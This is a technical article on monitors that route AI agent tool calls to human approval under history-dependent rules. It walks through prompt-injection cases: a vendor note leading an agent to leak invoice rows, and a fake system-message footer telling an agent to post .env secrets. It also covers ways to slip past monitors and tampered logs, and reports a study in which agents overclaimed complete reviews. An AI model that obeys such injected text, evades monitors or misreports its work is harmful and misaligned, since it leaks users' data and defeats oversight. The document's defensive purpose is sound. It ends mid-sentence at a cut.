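# Human approval of AI agent actions flagged by history-dependent rules

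## Rules about earlier steps, and why they end in a question to a person

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a request for one action, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. Many products pause the agent before a step with serious consequences and ask a person to allow or deny it. Often the reason for the pause is clear from the step itself, such as deleting a folder or paying a stranger. Some rules, however, forbid a step only because of what the agent did earlier. For example, a rule may let an agent send a file to an accountant at nine o'clock but not at ten, because the agent filled the file with private data in between. The second request doesn't include that history, which a person needs in order to judge it.

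### Agents, tool calls and monitors

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which an agent runs. At each turn, an application passes the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with either text for the user or the name of a tool and the arguments for it. If the reply names a tool, the application runs it, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model gives a final answer. The model only produces text, and the application controls whether a requested call goes ahead. A monitor is a program outside the model that works between the request and the call. It records events, checks each action against the rules and can hold it back.

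The model's own judgement is too weak a safeguard because models make mistakes and are open to prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads causes it to ignore its developer's instructions or carry out unauthorised tasks. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all language models. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

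To enforce a rule about a single action, a monitor only has to check that call. For "never email this address", it compares the recipient with a list. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), works this way. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened before. That makes its rules easier to audit and to analyse automatically, but it also means they cannot cover sequences of actions.

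Whether an action breaks a history-dependent rule depends on earlier actions or on where the data came from. One such rule is "Send nothing outside after reading private files." *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives some everyday cases. A money transfer may be dangerous because of where the agent found the payee's details, a deletion because no one approved it, and a command to a physical device because it came too soon after the last one. Such rules are now in commercial use. *Temporal policies*, AWS's documentation for a product that enforces them, has an example in which an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came through within the previous hour. A sale breaks this rule if that approval is missing from the history.

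A rule's effect depends on which events the history contains. Suppose a rule caps an agent's total transfers at $5,000, and the agent asks for three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. The rule can count either completed or requested transfers, and InfoQ notes that these two versions differ by one word. If the monitor adds up completed transfers, it finds none yet and allows all three. If it adds up requests, it stops the third.

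### Memory as a state

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes how a monitor can record the past as the state of an abstract machine, which he called a security automaton. The machine consists of states and the permitted moves between them. His first example, which bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file, needs two states and starts in "no file read".

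| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Go to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | No permitted move | Stay |

The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and feeds it each step the program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the program continues and the automaton updates its state. If it has none, as when the program tries to send a message after reading a file, the monitor terminates the program.

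The monitor only has to remember one bit here, but the rule is crude. An agent that has opened a harmless file, such as the canteen menu, can't send anything for the rest of the session. A designer can have the monitor track more detail, as in another of Schneider's automata, which keeps a full table of who holds which rights to which objects. But the rule still depends on how it defines a send. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and Schneider points out that the designer has to identify every one.

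### Memory as labels on data

The alternative is to attach the memory to the data as a label, which records how far to trust the data or who may read it. Whatever the agent makes from that data inherits the label. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an agent that has access to a sensitive inventory file and a harmless status report. The agent uploads the report to an outside site, copies the inventory over the report, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical. Their monitor allows the first upload because the report is labelled "public" at that point. The copy changes the label to "sensitive", so the monitor denies the second upload. The result is the same if the agent moves the inventory through a temporary file, because each copy passes the label along. The agent can still upload an unrelated public file, which the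 two-state automaton above would forbid.

When an agent makes something from several inputs, the monitor has to combine their labels. The usual rule picks the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as every input's. Mathematicians call this the join and write it ⊔. For trust, a simple scheme has two labels, and trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted: a summary that draws on the user's own notes and on a stranger's web page is untrusted. For secrecy, the label can be the set of people who may read the data, and the join is then the overlap of the sets. In an example from Costa and colleagues, A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. A text made from both is open only to

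{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A never had access to the second document, and D never had access to the first.

Labels of this kind catch leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a user called Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not send a reply to Marco on its own authority. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply.

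A monitor cannot reliably determine which sentences in a conversation led the model to propose a call. In the basic design that Costa and colleagues describe, each new output therefore gets the combined label of everything the model has read so far, so a single untrusted email makes every later tool call in that conversation untrusted. Their own system, Fides, reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation until the model needs it. Just before each call, the monitor checks the labels and can require that an action with consequences be trusted and that data go only to people who may read it.

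### The auditor and the invoices

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that depends on this kind of memory, and reports a user study of approval screens, based on similar cases. A user has an agent reconcile invoices from suppliers and report the result to an outside auditor, who should get "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent opens a vendor's note containing injected instructions, which lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor.

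Each part of the request is acceptable on its own. The agent has permission to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the name report.csv would suit either the totals or the rows. Suppose the system sends an approval request, a message that pauses an action and asks a person to allow or deny it. If the message names only the tool, the file and the recipient, everything it tells the approver (the person who answers, who may or may not be the agent's user) favours allowing the action. The reason to deny it is how the attachment relates to the rows it came from and to the restriction the user stated at the start.

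Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, meaning one that a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events, or to the files and data it depends on. A local violation is evident from the call and its arguments, as when an agent tries to send money to a prohibited recipient. Highlighting the recipient on the screen is enough to expose the bad transfer, but it would not expose the violation in the invoice example. Cumulative violations are also harder for software to detect. In a test on scripted cases, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones.

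The invoice case is also hard for both kinds of memory. An automaton with the rule "no email after reading raw invoices" would stop the bad report but also the honest one, because the agent has to read the rows to add them up. Cautious labels have the same problem, because totals come from rows and so inherit the rows' label. Hossain and colleagues' monitor keeps the ancestry of every input it saw going into a file, whether or not the agent copied anything from that input. To tell the two reports apart, it has to compare the way the agent made the file with the phrase "summary totals only", which is ordinary language and open to interpretation in borderline cases. For example, the rule may not settle whether a subtotal for each supplier counts as a summary, but the user knows.

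### Why the monitor asks

Schneider's monitors halt the program. He acknowledged that this might seem draconian and considered notifying the program so that it could try another step. *More Enforceable Security Policies* later defined monitors that can suppress an action, or insert others, while the program keeps running. A monitor can also request approval and hold the step until a person answers.

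A monitor that never misses an information flow will also stop harmless actions, which is one argument for asking a person. Schneider showed that a monitor of this type cannot enforce a ban on information flow exactly, because whether information flows from one place to another depends partly on what the program would have done in runs that never took place. Monitors that aim to prevent leaks therefore enforce something stricter. In Tether, for example, if a script reads one file and later writes another, Sistla and colleagues treat the second file as a descendant of the first, even when their contents are unrelated.

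Refusing flagged actions outright leaves some tasks unfinished. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to prompt injection while they do office and banking tasks. The paper proposes that the monitor let compliant calls run and ask a person only about those it cannot show to be compliant. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules of their own, of the form "no risky action without an earlier approval", on recorded AgentDojo runs. The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs, and the paper recommends using them to sort cases for human review rather than to block actions automatically. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules in effect reacted only to the type of action, not to what had happened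 earlier. Recordings that included approvals might well produce fewer false alarms.

The other argument is about authority. Alex may want Marco to have the sales figures, and a label can't show that, so the rules in Microsoft's prototypes can allow an action, deny it, or ask a person. Meta also provides for human approval, in a rule about whole sessions. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it handles untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, Meta wants the agent supervised, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly, in which case the pause gives no protection.

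Some violations deserve a flat refusal, so the designer of a monitor like the one that stopped the email to the auditor must choose which ones go to a person. An approver can judge the invoice case only if the monitor has kept the provenance of report.csv, meaning the recorded origin of its data and the steps through which that data passed, so recording has to start long before an approval is requested. The designer must also decide how much of that record to show the approver, and in what form. The approval has to apply to the version of report.csv the approver saw, because the agent could rewrite the file after the approval and before sending the email. An approval may cover only this email and leave the rule in force (a one-time exception), or it may cover later emails as well (a standing exception). The agent also needs other work, or a safe way to pause, when the approver is unavailable.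 Because all of this depends on approvers reading what they approve, the designer has to find out whether they do, and decide whether to let an automated reviewer, a second model, answer some of the requests before a person sees them.

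## Choosing which violations to send to a person

When the agent in the invoice case tries to email report.csv, the monitor can block the email, allow it, or hold it and ask the user. Wrongly blocking the email leaves the auditor without the totals, while wrongly allowing it sends out the raw rows. Asking avoids both mistakes if the user answers well, but it interrupts the user and delays the task, so a monitor can't ask about everything.

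### Block, allow or ask

Published designs differ on which actions a person should review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies its deny rules, then its allow rules, and sends a person every case that no rule covers, important or not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sends a person the actions that are lawful but consequential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) would require approval less often, only when an action would expand the agent's permissions or when it is unclear whether the user has authorised it. If several tool calls carry out one decision that the user has already approved, they don't each need a new approval.

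The narrowest of these policies suits history-dependent rules best. Every email to the auditor has consequences, so a user who had to confirm each one would mostly be approving harmless emails. The bad email differs from the others because it goes beyond the "summary totals only" limit.

A designer could also leave the sorting to users. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group saw fewer prompts than a group that had to approve every action (10.9 against 18.0), but the share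 of overreach it blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under these rules, participants had approved 133.

Yan's rules applied to kinds of action regardless of history, and the groups differed in several ways, so the study doesn't establish why protection fell. But an "ask" rule only postpones a decision, so if a designer already knows that an action should never happen, a rule that blocks it is safer than one that asks a person.

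### When the monitor doesn't know

The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for cases like the invoices returns one of three verdicts: "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It first checks its record of the data behind the action. If the record has a gap, it returns "unknown", whatever the rest of the record contains. If the record is complete, the monitor works out what the action would do and returns "violation" if that conflicts with the user's restriction, or "allowed" if it doesn't. Without the "unknown" verdict, it would have to classify an action as allowed or a violation even when evidence was missing.

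Suppose the agent made report.csv with a tool that keeps no record of the files it opens. The monitor can't determine whether report.csv contains the raw rows, but the user can open it and check. This is the main argument for sending unknowns to a person, who may be able to supply the missing fact. When the monitor has already established a violation, the person instead has to decide whether to make an exception, and needs the authority to do so.

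The alternative is to block unknowns, but agents then finish fewer harmless tasks when records have gaps. In one test, Hossain and colleagues had the monitor block both violations and unknowns. With complete records, an agent using the small model Llama-3.1-8B finished 100 of 120 harmless tasks, or 83.3%. With gaps in the records, completion fell to 76.7%. They suggest sending unknowns to the reviewer instead, with a statement of what evidence is missing, but they did not test this.

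How useful those questions would be depends on how common violations are. In the scripted test described earlier, where half the cases were violations, the monitor gave these verdicts:

| Case | Violation | Unknown | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 violations | 107 | 6 | 7 |
| 120 harmless actions | 5 | 2 | 113 |

Six of the eight unknowns were real violations, so reviewing them would have been worth a person's time. But if only one action in a hundred broke a rule, the same error rates would produce about 34 unknowns in 2,000 actions, and only one would be a violation. There would also be about 100 alerts, of which 18 would be correct. These error rates are rough estimates from a small test, but they show that even a fairly accurate monitor can send an approver mostly harmless requests.

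An attacker may also benefit from the order of the checks. The monitor checks for gaps in the record before it checks for violations, so an injected instruction that steers the agent to an unrecorded tool can turn a clear violation into an unknown. If unknowns go to a person, that person might approve an action the monitor would otherwise have refused. For the most damaging actions, a monitor should therefore refuse unknowns too.

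A user's restriction can be unclear even when the record is complete, as may be the case with the supplier subtotals. None of the three verdicts covers this, because "unknown" refers only to missing evidence. A designer who wants the user to settle such cases, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends, has to make ambiguity another reason to ask.

### Violations that no approval can excuse

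Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a category of action that users cannot approve during a task. In its "auto mode", a second model called a classifier checks tool calls in place of most approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which the classifier should never approve. The built-in example is data exfiltration, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside site. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so one careless click during a task can't allow it.

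Anthropic's documentation separates hard denies from "soft denies", which cover destructive actions that a user may well want. The classifier lifts a soft deny, but not a hard one, if the settings list an exception or the user has asked for that exact action. For example, a request to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't. A user who asks for the exact action has in effect approved it in advance, so asking again would add little.

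An organisation can go further and forbid actions to its own staff through deny rules in the settings that administrators manage. These rules take effect before the classifier sees the call, and users can't override them. According to Anthropic, deny rules apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts. Administrators and users can also write "ask" rules, which force a prompt in auto mode. But these rules match the wording of a command, so a rule for commands that begin with "git push" misses the same push if the agent puts an option between the two words. Schneider's warning about finding every way to send a message applies here too, because a firm rule covers only the forms of an action that its author thought of.

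Whether to send a violation to a person depends as much on who has the right to approve it as on the harm it could cause. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) distinguishes actions that no human approval could permit, actions that an authorised person could permit, and cases where the customer only has to supply a missing detail. In the invoice case, the user wrote the restriction and can waive it. If company policy also bars suppliers' bank details from leaving the firm, the user's approval shouldn't count, and the monitor should refuse or find someone with the authority to decide.

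A flat refusal makes most sense when nobody available has that authority, or when the harm is permanent and honest requests are rare. Sending passwords to a stranger's server meets the second condition, but sending an auditor too much detail may not, since auditors often have good reasons to see invoices. A flat refusal also blocks the rare honest request, so users need a deliberate way around it, such as running the command themselves.

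### Turning a block into a question

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has a setting that lets developers choose whether to block a violation or ask a person about it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent can read the reports, read and write files, and post public comments. The developer sets two limits. The comment tool accepts only public data, and the file-writing tool won't run once the agent has read anything untrusted.

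An attacker then submits an issue about a failed build. In a footer written to look like a system message, the attacker claims that the user has authorised access to the project's secrets. The footer also includes instructions for the agent to read .env, a file where developers often keep passwords and keys, and to post the contents as a reply. If the model follows these instructions, the labels change as follows.

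| Agent's step | Label on the conversation | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the issue | Untrusted, public | Allows it |
| Reads .env | Untrusted, private | Allows it |
| Tries to post the contents | Untrusted, private | Stops it, because the comment tool accepts only public data |

If the footer had instead contained an instruction to overwrite a file, the monitor would have stopped that call because the conversation was untrusted. The monitor does not have to detect the attack in either case.

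By default, a call that violates a rule doesn't run, and the agent gets an error. If the developer turns on the setting approval_on_violation, the monitor instead sends the user an approval request that names the tool and the label that caused the stop. The user can then override the stop. Microsoft's documentation suggests blocking without approval requests for production systems in low-trust environments, and approval requests for interactive use, development and testing. It also describes a dry run, in which the framework tracks labels but doesn't stop any calls. This lets a developer see how many calls the rules would stop, and so how many approval requests users would get, before turning enforcement on.

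The setting applies to every violation and has no separate category for hard denies, so the user could approve the theft of .env, which Claude Code's classifier would block outright. The user also gets approval requests for harmless work, because the file-reading tool in the example labels everything it returns as private. An agent that quotes a line of published source code in a reply would trigger the same kind of request as one that posts a password.

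The framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public by default. Treating it as untrusted may lead to needless questions about later actions. But if a developer forgets to label the file-reading tool, the confidentiality check treats the contents of .env as public and lets them through without asking the user.

### A trigger for the whole session

A monitor can also decide when to ask for approval by checking which properties a session combines, without tracking individual pieces of data. Meta's Agents Rule of Two requires supervision once a session has all three of the properties it lists. The GitHub agent has all three because it reads strangers' issues, can open private files and can post in public.

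In Meta's example, an email assistant receives spam with a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The designer can remove any one of the three properties. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or run in a test environment without private data. It could also keep access to both spam and the inbox, but send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. If a person checks the draft, the approval request comes just before data would leave.

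The order of events can make it unnecessary to ask a person. Meta describes an agent that starts by browsing the internet without access to internal systems. It may then gain that access if it permanently loses its ability to communicate externally. The agent can therefore never combine receiving an attacker's instructions, reading private data and sending that data out.

This trigger is easy to apply because the monitor needs only three facts about the session. But once a session has all three properties, an outgoing message needs supervision even if it contains nothing private. The trigger also misses leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example of Alex's unanswered email, an assistant that reads only trusted colleagues' messages has two of the three properties, so it needs no approval, but it could still send Priya's sales figures to Marco. Meta says the rule doesn't protect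 against an agent's own mistakes. The rule can therefore serve as a minimum standard against prompt injection, but it can't replace checks on where data goes.

### Why cautious tracking raises false alarms

Monitors that track data also request approval too often, because they assume influence wherever they can't rule it out. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to the shell, the program through which an agent runs typed commands. A single command can start other programs and open many files, and its text may not reveal which ones, so the monitor tracks what the command does as it runs.

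The monitor's simplifications cause false alarms. It treats opening a file as reading all of it, and it gives everything a command writes the combined label of all the command's inputs. It also ignores the order of reading and writing within a command. Suppose a script copies some public notes and then opens the payroll file to count its lines. The monitor labels the copy secret, although the script made it before opening the payroll file. If the agent later tries to upload the copy, the user gets an approval request even though the copy can't contain payroll data.

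Kim and colleagues point out that more exact tracking would require either analysis tailored to each programming language or extra code that would slow the programs down.

Another option is to estimate which inputs affected the result. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for labels that a cautious monitor attaches because of inputs that didn't flow into the result. On an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, its method removed 50.0% of this creep but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. A rule that blocked consequential actions based on untrusted data stopped all 34 attack calls in the test. That is encouraging, but 34 calls is a small sample, and a monitor that sometimes drops a correct label can't guarantee that a person will be asked about every violation.

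A monitor that raises many false alarms can still miss violations. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested Fides, the system by Costa and colleagues, on 400 scenarios and counted 106 false alarms and 92 misses. Fides treats a path from a data source to an outgoing action as strong evidence that data flowed along it, so it raised alarms when the source and the action merely shared a topic. It missed cases in which the agent reworded the data, reused it in a later session, or let it influence a choice without including it in the final call. NeuroTaint, a tracker that also analyzes the meaning of the text, raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 flows. The monitor by Kim and colleagues addresses the problem of reuse in later sessions by storing labels with the files themselves, so the labels persist between sessions.

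### Counting the questions

To compare designs, Kolluri and colleagues count how often an agent would need a person. For each task i, let v(i) be the number of tool calls that the monitor can't show to comply with the rules. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of such calls in the tasks that the agent completes:

load = Σ v(i), summed over completed tasks.

The second measure, TCR@k, is the task completion rate with at most k approvals per task. For a set of n tasks,

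TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v(i) ≤ k) / n.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes without asking anyone. TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate, with no limit on questions. Here is an example with three tasks:

| Task | Completed? | Calls needing approval |
|---|---|---|
| Book a meeting room | Yes | 0 |
| Pay the bills listed in an email | Yes | 3 |
| Reorganise a shared folder | No | 5 |

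The load is 0 + 3 = 3. TCR@0 is 1/3, because only the room booking needs no approval. TCR@1 and TCR@2 are also 1/3. TCR@3 is 2/3, because the agent can now pay the bills, and TCR stays at 2/3 however many more questions the user will answer.

The load excludes the five calls in the failed task. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a person would reject some of those calls and stop the agent once it was clearly making no progress. But the person would probably answer a few questions before giving up, so the load understates the burden. The load is also a total, so a design that fails more often can have a lower one, and readers need the completion rate to interpret it.

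### How far better tracking cuts the questions

Kolluri and colleagues used these measures to compare four designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks. The simplest asks the user to approve every consequential action. The second adds labels and asks only when a call fails the check. The third, Fides, also hides untrusted text from the model until the model needs it. The fourth, their own Prudentia, tells the model which labels and rules apply so that it can plan around them. The model must state why it needs hidden text, and which tools it will call afterwards, before opening it. It can also ask the user to endorse the text (accept it as trusted). In one run, the user wanted a password-reset link from an email. The model opened the email without asking for endorsement because it planned no consequential action afterwards.

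The results below are averages over five runs with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Design | Load | Tasks completed | Completed with no approvals (TCR@0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every consequential action | 48.2 | 62.5% | 24.3% |
| Add labels | 32.4 | 62.5% | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 64.3% | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 69.8% | 59.1% |

Labels alone removed a third of the questions without changing the completion rate, and hiding untrusted text removed many more. Prudentia's further reduction was small on this model but much larger on two other 2025 models. On o4-mini, switching from Fides to Prudentia reduced the load from 36.8 to 19.2 and completion from 75.7% to 73.2%. On GPT-5, Prudentia cut the load from 41.3 to 7.3 and completed slightly more tasks.

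However, the gain depends on the model. On the older GPT-4o, Prudentia had a higher load than Fides (23.8 against 7.8), although it also completed more tasks (61.4% against 56.3%). Planning also takes time, and with o3-mini Prudentia needed about two to two and a half times as many turns as the design that only added labels. None of these runs included attacks, and the load counts assume that a person would approve every flagged call in a completed task.

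Kim and colleagues tested their monitored shell in November 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. They used 17 office tasks of their own, such as planning a week around a calendar, and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They mainly compared the shell with a permissive sandbox, which allows every operation. This sandbox can't show that an action is safe, so in the test it requested approval for every call it couldn't verify as safe. The table gives results first with an approver who is always right, then with no approver.

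| Tasks | System | Requests per completed task | Completed with approver | Completed without approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Permissive sandbox | 6.7 | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| Office | FLOWSH | 1.2 | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | Permissive sandbox | 9.7 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | FLOWSH | 0.4 | 67.8% | 61.8% |

With an approver, FLOWSH cut requests by a factor of 5.8 on the office tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench compared with the permissive sandbox, which asks the user often. Its completion rate was lower by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively. On Terminal-Bench, a simpler label system that asked about every shell command completed as many runs as FLOWSH, 181, but needed 1,707 requests compared with FLOWSH's 78.

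Some of the drop in task completion has little to do with approvals. In 21 of the 86 Terminal-Bench runs that FLOWSH failed, the task needed a program to keep running in the background, but FLOWSH ends every program when its command finishes. In the six failed office runs, by contrast, the agent left out a necessary step involving untrusted material, such as opening a link in a bug report.

All the approval requests on harmless office tasks came from tasks that combined untrusted input with private data, which averaged 2.48 requests per completed task. Meta's rule covers a similar combination. The approver also helped most on these tasks, raising completion from 22.2% to 77.8%. Across all the office tasks, it raised completion from 58.8% to 88.2%, but on Terminal-Bench only from 61.8% to 67.8%. For work that rarely mixes private and untrusted data, a designer could block every violation with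 a fairly small loss in completed tasks.

Kim and colleagues also built 19 attacks into the office tasks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the malicious text. With no approver, all 51 attacks that reached the model in the permissive sandbox succeeded, while FLOWSH blocked all 40 that reached the model there. With an approver, the malicious text reached the model in 45 FLOWSH runs. In 39 of them, the first request concerned the attack itself, so the user would have had no earlier, harmless requests to click through. In the permissive sandbox, it took an average of 4.1 requests to reach the one that stopped the attack.

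The approver in these tests was a simulation that denied every call influenced by an attack and approved everything else. The results therefore measure how many questions a person would face and how much work depends on the answers. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the information their monitor collects would help real people answer correctly.

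## Recording the evidence an approver will need

In the invoice case, the agent copies the raw rows before it asks to email report.csv. The copying looks ordinary when it happens because reading invoices is part of the task. The monitor therefore has to record ordinary steps from the start of the session.

### What to store about each step

Hossain and colleagues call their system the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Its recorder stores five things about every event. For the step in which the agent writes report.csv, the entry might look like this:

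| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Operation | Write a file |
| Actual arguments | The name report.csv and the choice of rows |
| Resources involved | The invoice table and report.csv |
| Observed effects | report.csv now exists and holds those rows |
| Provenance references | The earlier event in which the agent read the invoice table |

A call's arguments and effects need separate fields because the call can fail or do more than its arguments suggest. A transfer cap depends on the effects if it limits completed transfers, and on the arguments if it limits requested ones.

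Not every proposed standard requires a record of the action's arguments, the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examined a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft's seven minimum fields for an audit record include the action the agent requested but not its arguments, so an email to the auditor and an email to a stranger would look the same in the record.

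The monitor uses these events to build a graph that connects files and other items by three kinds of link: "derived from", "copied to" and "granted access to". "Granted access to" links cover disclosures in which the agent sends nothing. For example, if the agent adds the auditor to a shared folder, the auditor can open every file there.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a more detailed graph, with a separate link for each argument of a call. For the email to the auditor, the graph would link the recipient's address to the user's prompt and the attachment to a file. For a bank transfer, it could show that the amount came from the user but the account number came from a stranger's email. If an argument's source isn't in the graph, Agent-Sentry labels the source unknown and treats the argument as if an attacker had supplied it.

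*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording such links with PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that has relations such as "used", "wasGeneratedBy" and "wasDerivedFrom". The paper warns that a task with dozens of calls and thousands of documents produces a provenance graph too large to search quickly. One remedy it mentions is to keep full provenance for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest.

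That remedy works poorly for history-dependent rules, because reading the invoices looks like a low-risk action and becomes important only when the agent tries to send something out. It would be safer to choose based on the data, keeping full links for anything that is private or comes from an untrusted source.

### Why the agent's own account won't do

The easiest way to get this history would be to have the agent summarise its work when it asks for approval. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how far such summaries match what agents did. They gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. They compared the reports with the recorded tool calls, and counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached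 the model.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent did not cover every file. Of the reports from those runs, 52.8% explicitly claimed a complete review and 27.5% didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review had a miss rate about 1.8 times as high as those that really had read everything.

Nobody was attacking these agents, but in the invoice case the vendor's note could include a false description of report.csv for the agent to repeat. The approver would then be reading the attacker's text. Hossain and colleagues' recorder therefore captures the agent's calls and never reads the agent's description of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's reasoning along with its calls and their outcomes. The reasoning may help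 an investigator, but like the agent's description of its calls, it is text the model wrote.

Records made outside the model can still be incomplete, because the harness, the software that passes the model's calls to the tools, can leave things out. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) reports an example in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in them showed that calls were missing.

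A common safeguard for logs is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the previous one so that later changes can be detected. Dai and colleagues added one to another harness, aider, and then made aider write false records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and adding an invented sentence in 14 more. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because it only detects changes made after the harness writes the record. Many agents lack even this protection. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

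People can't make up for a bad record by reading it carefully. Dai and colleagues altered one entry in each of 115 records and showed the altered and original copies separately to readers. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The model that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals.

Comparing the record with a second one worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness that logged all traffic with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 of aider's false records. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about invented or rewritten entries in 84 unaltered records.

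The ledger needs both its log of model traffic and its log of processes. In one experiment, a program changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached either the model or the harness's own log. The log of model traffic then contained the same false result, but the log of processes still had the test's real exit code, which showed that the test had failed. The monitor should therefore collect evidence for approvals where calls and data leave the harness, not from the harness's own log.

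### Following report.csv step by step

Once the monitor has reliable events, it can work out each file's ancestry, the set of sources that may have contributed to it. Hossain and colleagues use one rule. If the agent writes a new item z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, and L(z) stands for the ancestry of z, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The symbol ∪ joins sets together, and ⊇ means "contains at least". So the new file keeps every ancestor of every input.

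Suppose the agent makes report.csv by way of a working file:

| Step | Ancestry afterwards |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the invoice table | invoice table: {invoice table} |
| It copies the raw rows into work.csv | work.csv: {invoice table} |
| It combines work.csv with a list of supplier names to write report.csv | report.csv: {invoice table, supplier list} |
| It deletes work.csv | report.csv: {invoice table, supplier list} |

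The invoice table is linked to report.csv only through work.csv, which the agent has since deleted. The link remains because report.csv inherited the ancestry of work.csv before the deletion.

When the agent asks to email report.csv, the monitor determines that the email would send the auditor a file derived from the raw invoices. It then checks this against the restriction "summary totals only". Because a file containing only totals would also be derived from the invoices, the monitor needs the recorded operations to tell whether the agent added the rows up or merely selected them. It keeps the numbers of the events it based its verdict on so that an approver can look them up.

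### Recording what a shell command does

This method assumes that the monitor can observe a tool's inputs, but the text of a shell command may not reveal them. For example, the agent might run a script called make_report that opens the invoice table and downloads exchange rates. FLOWSH, the monitored shell by Kim and colleagues, uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, to record every file the command opens. It also sends all network traffic through a proxy, which records every site the command contacts.

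FLOWSH then joins the labels of everything the command may have used:

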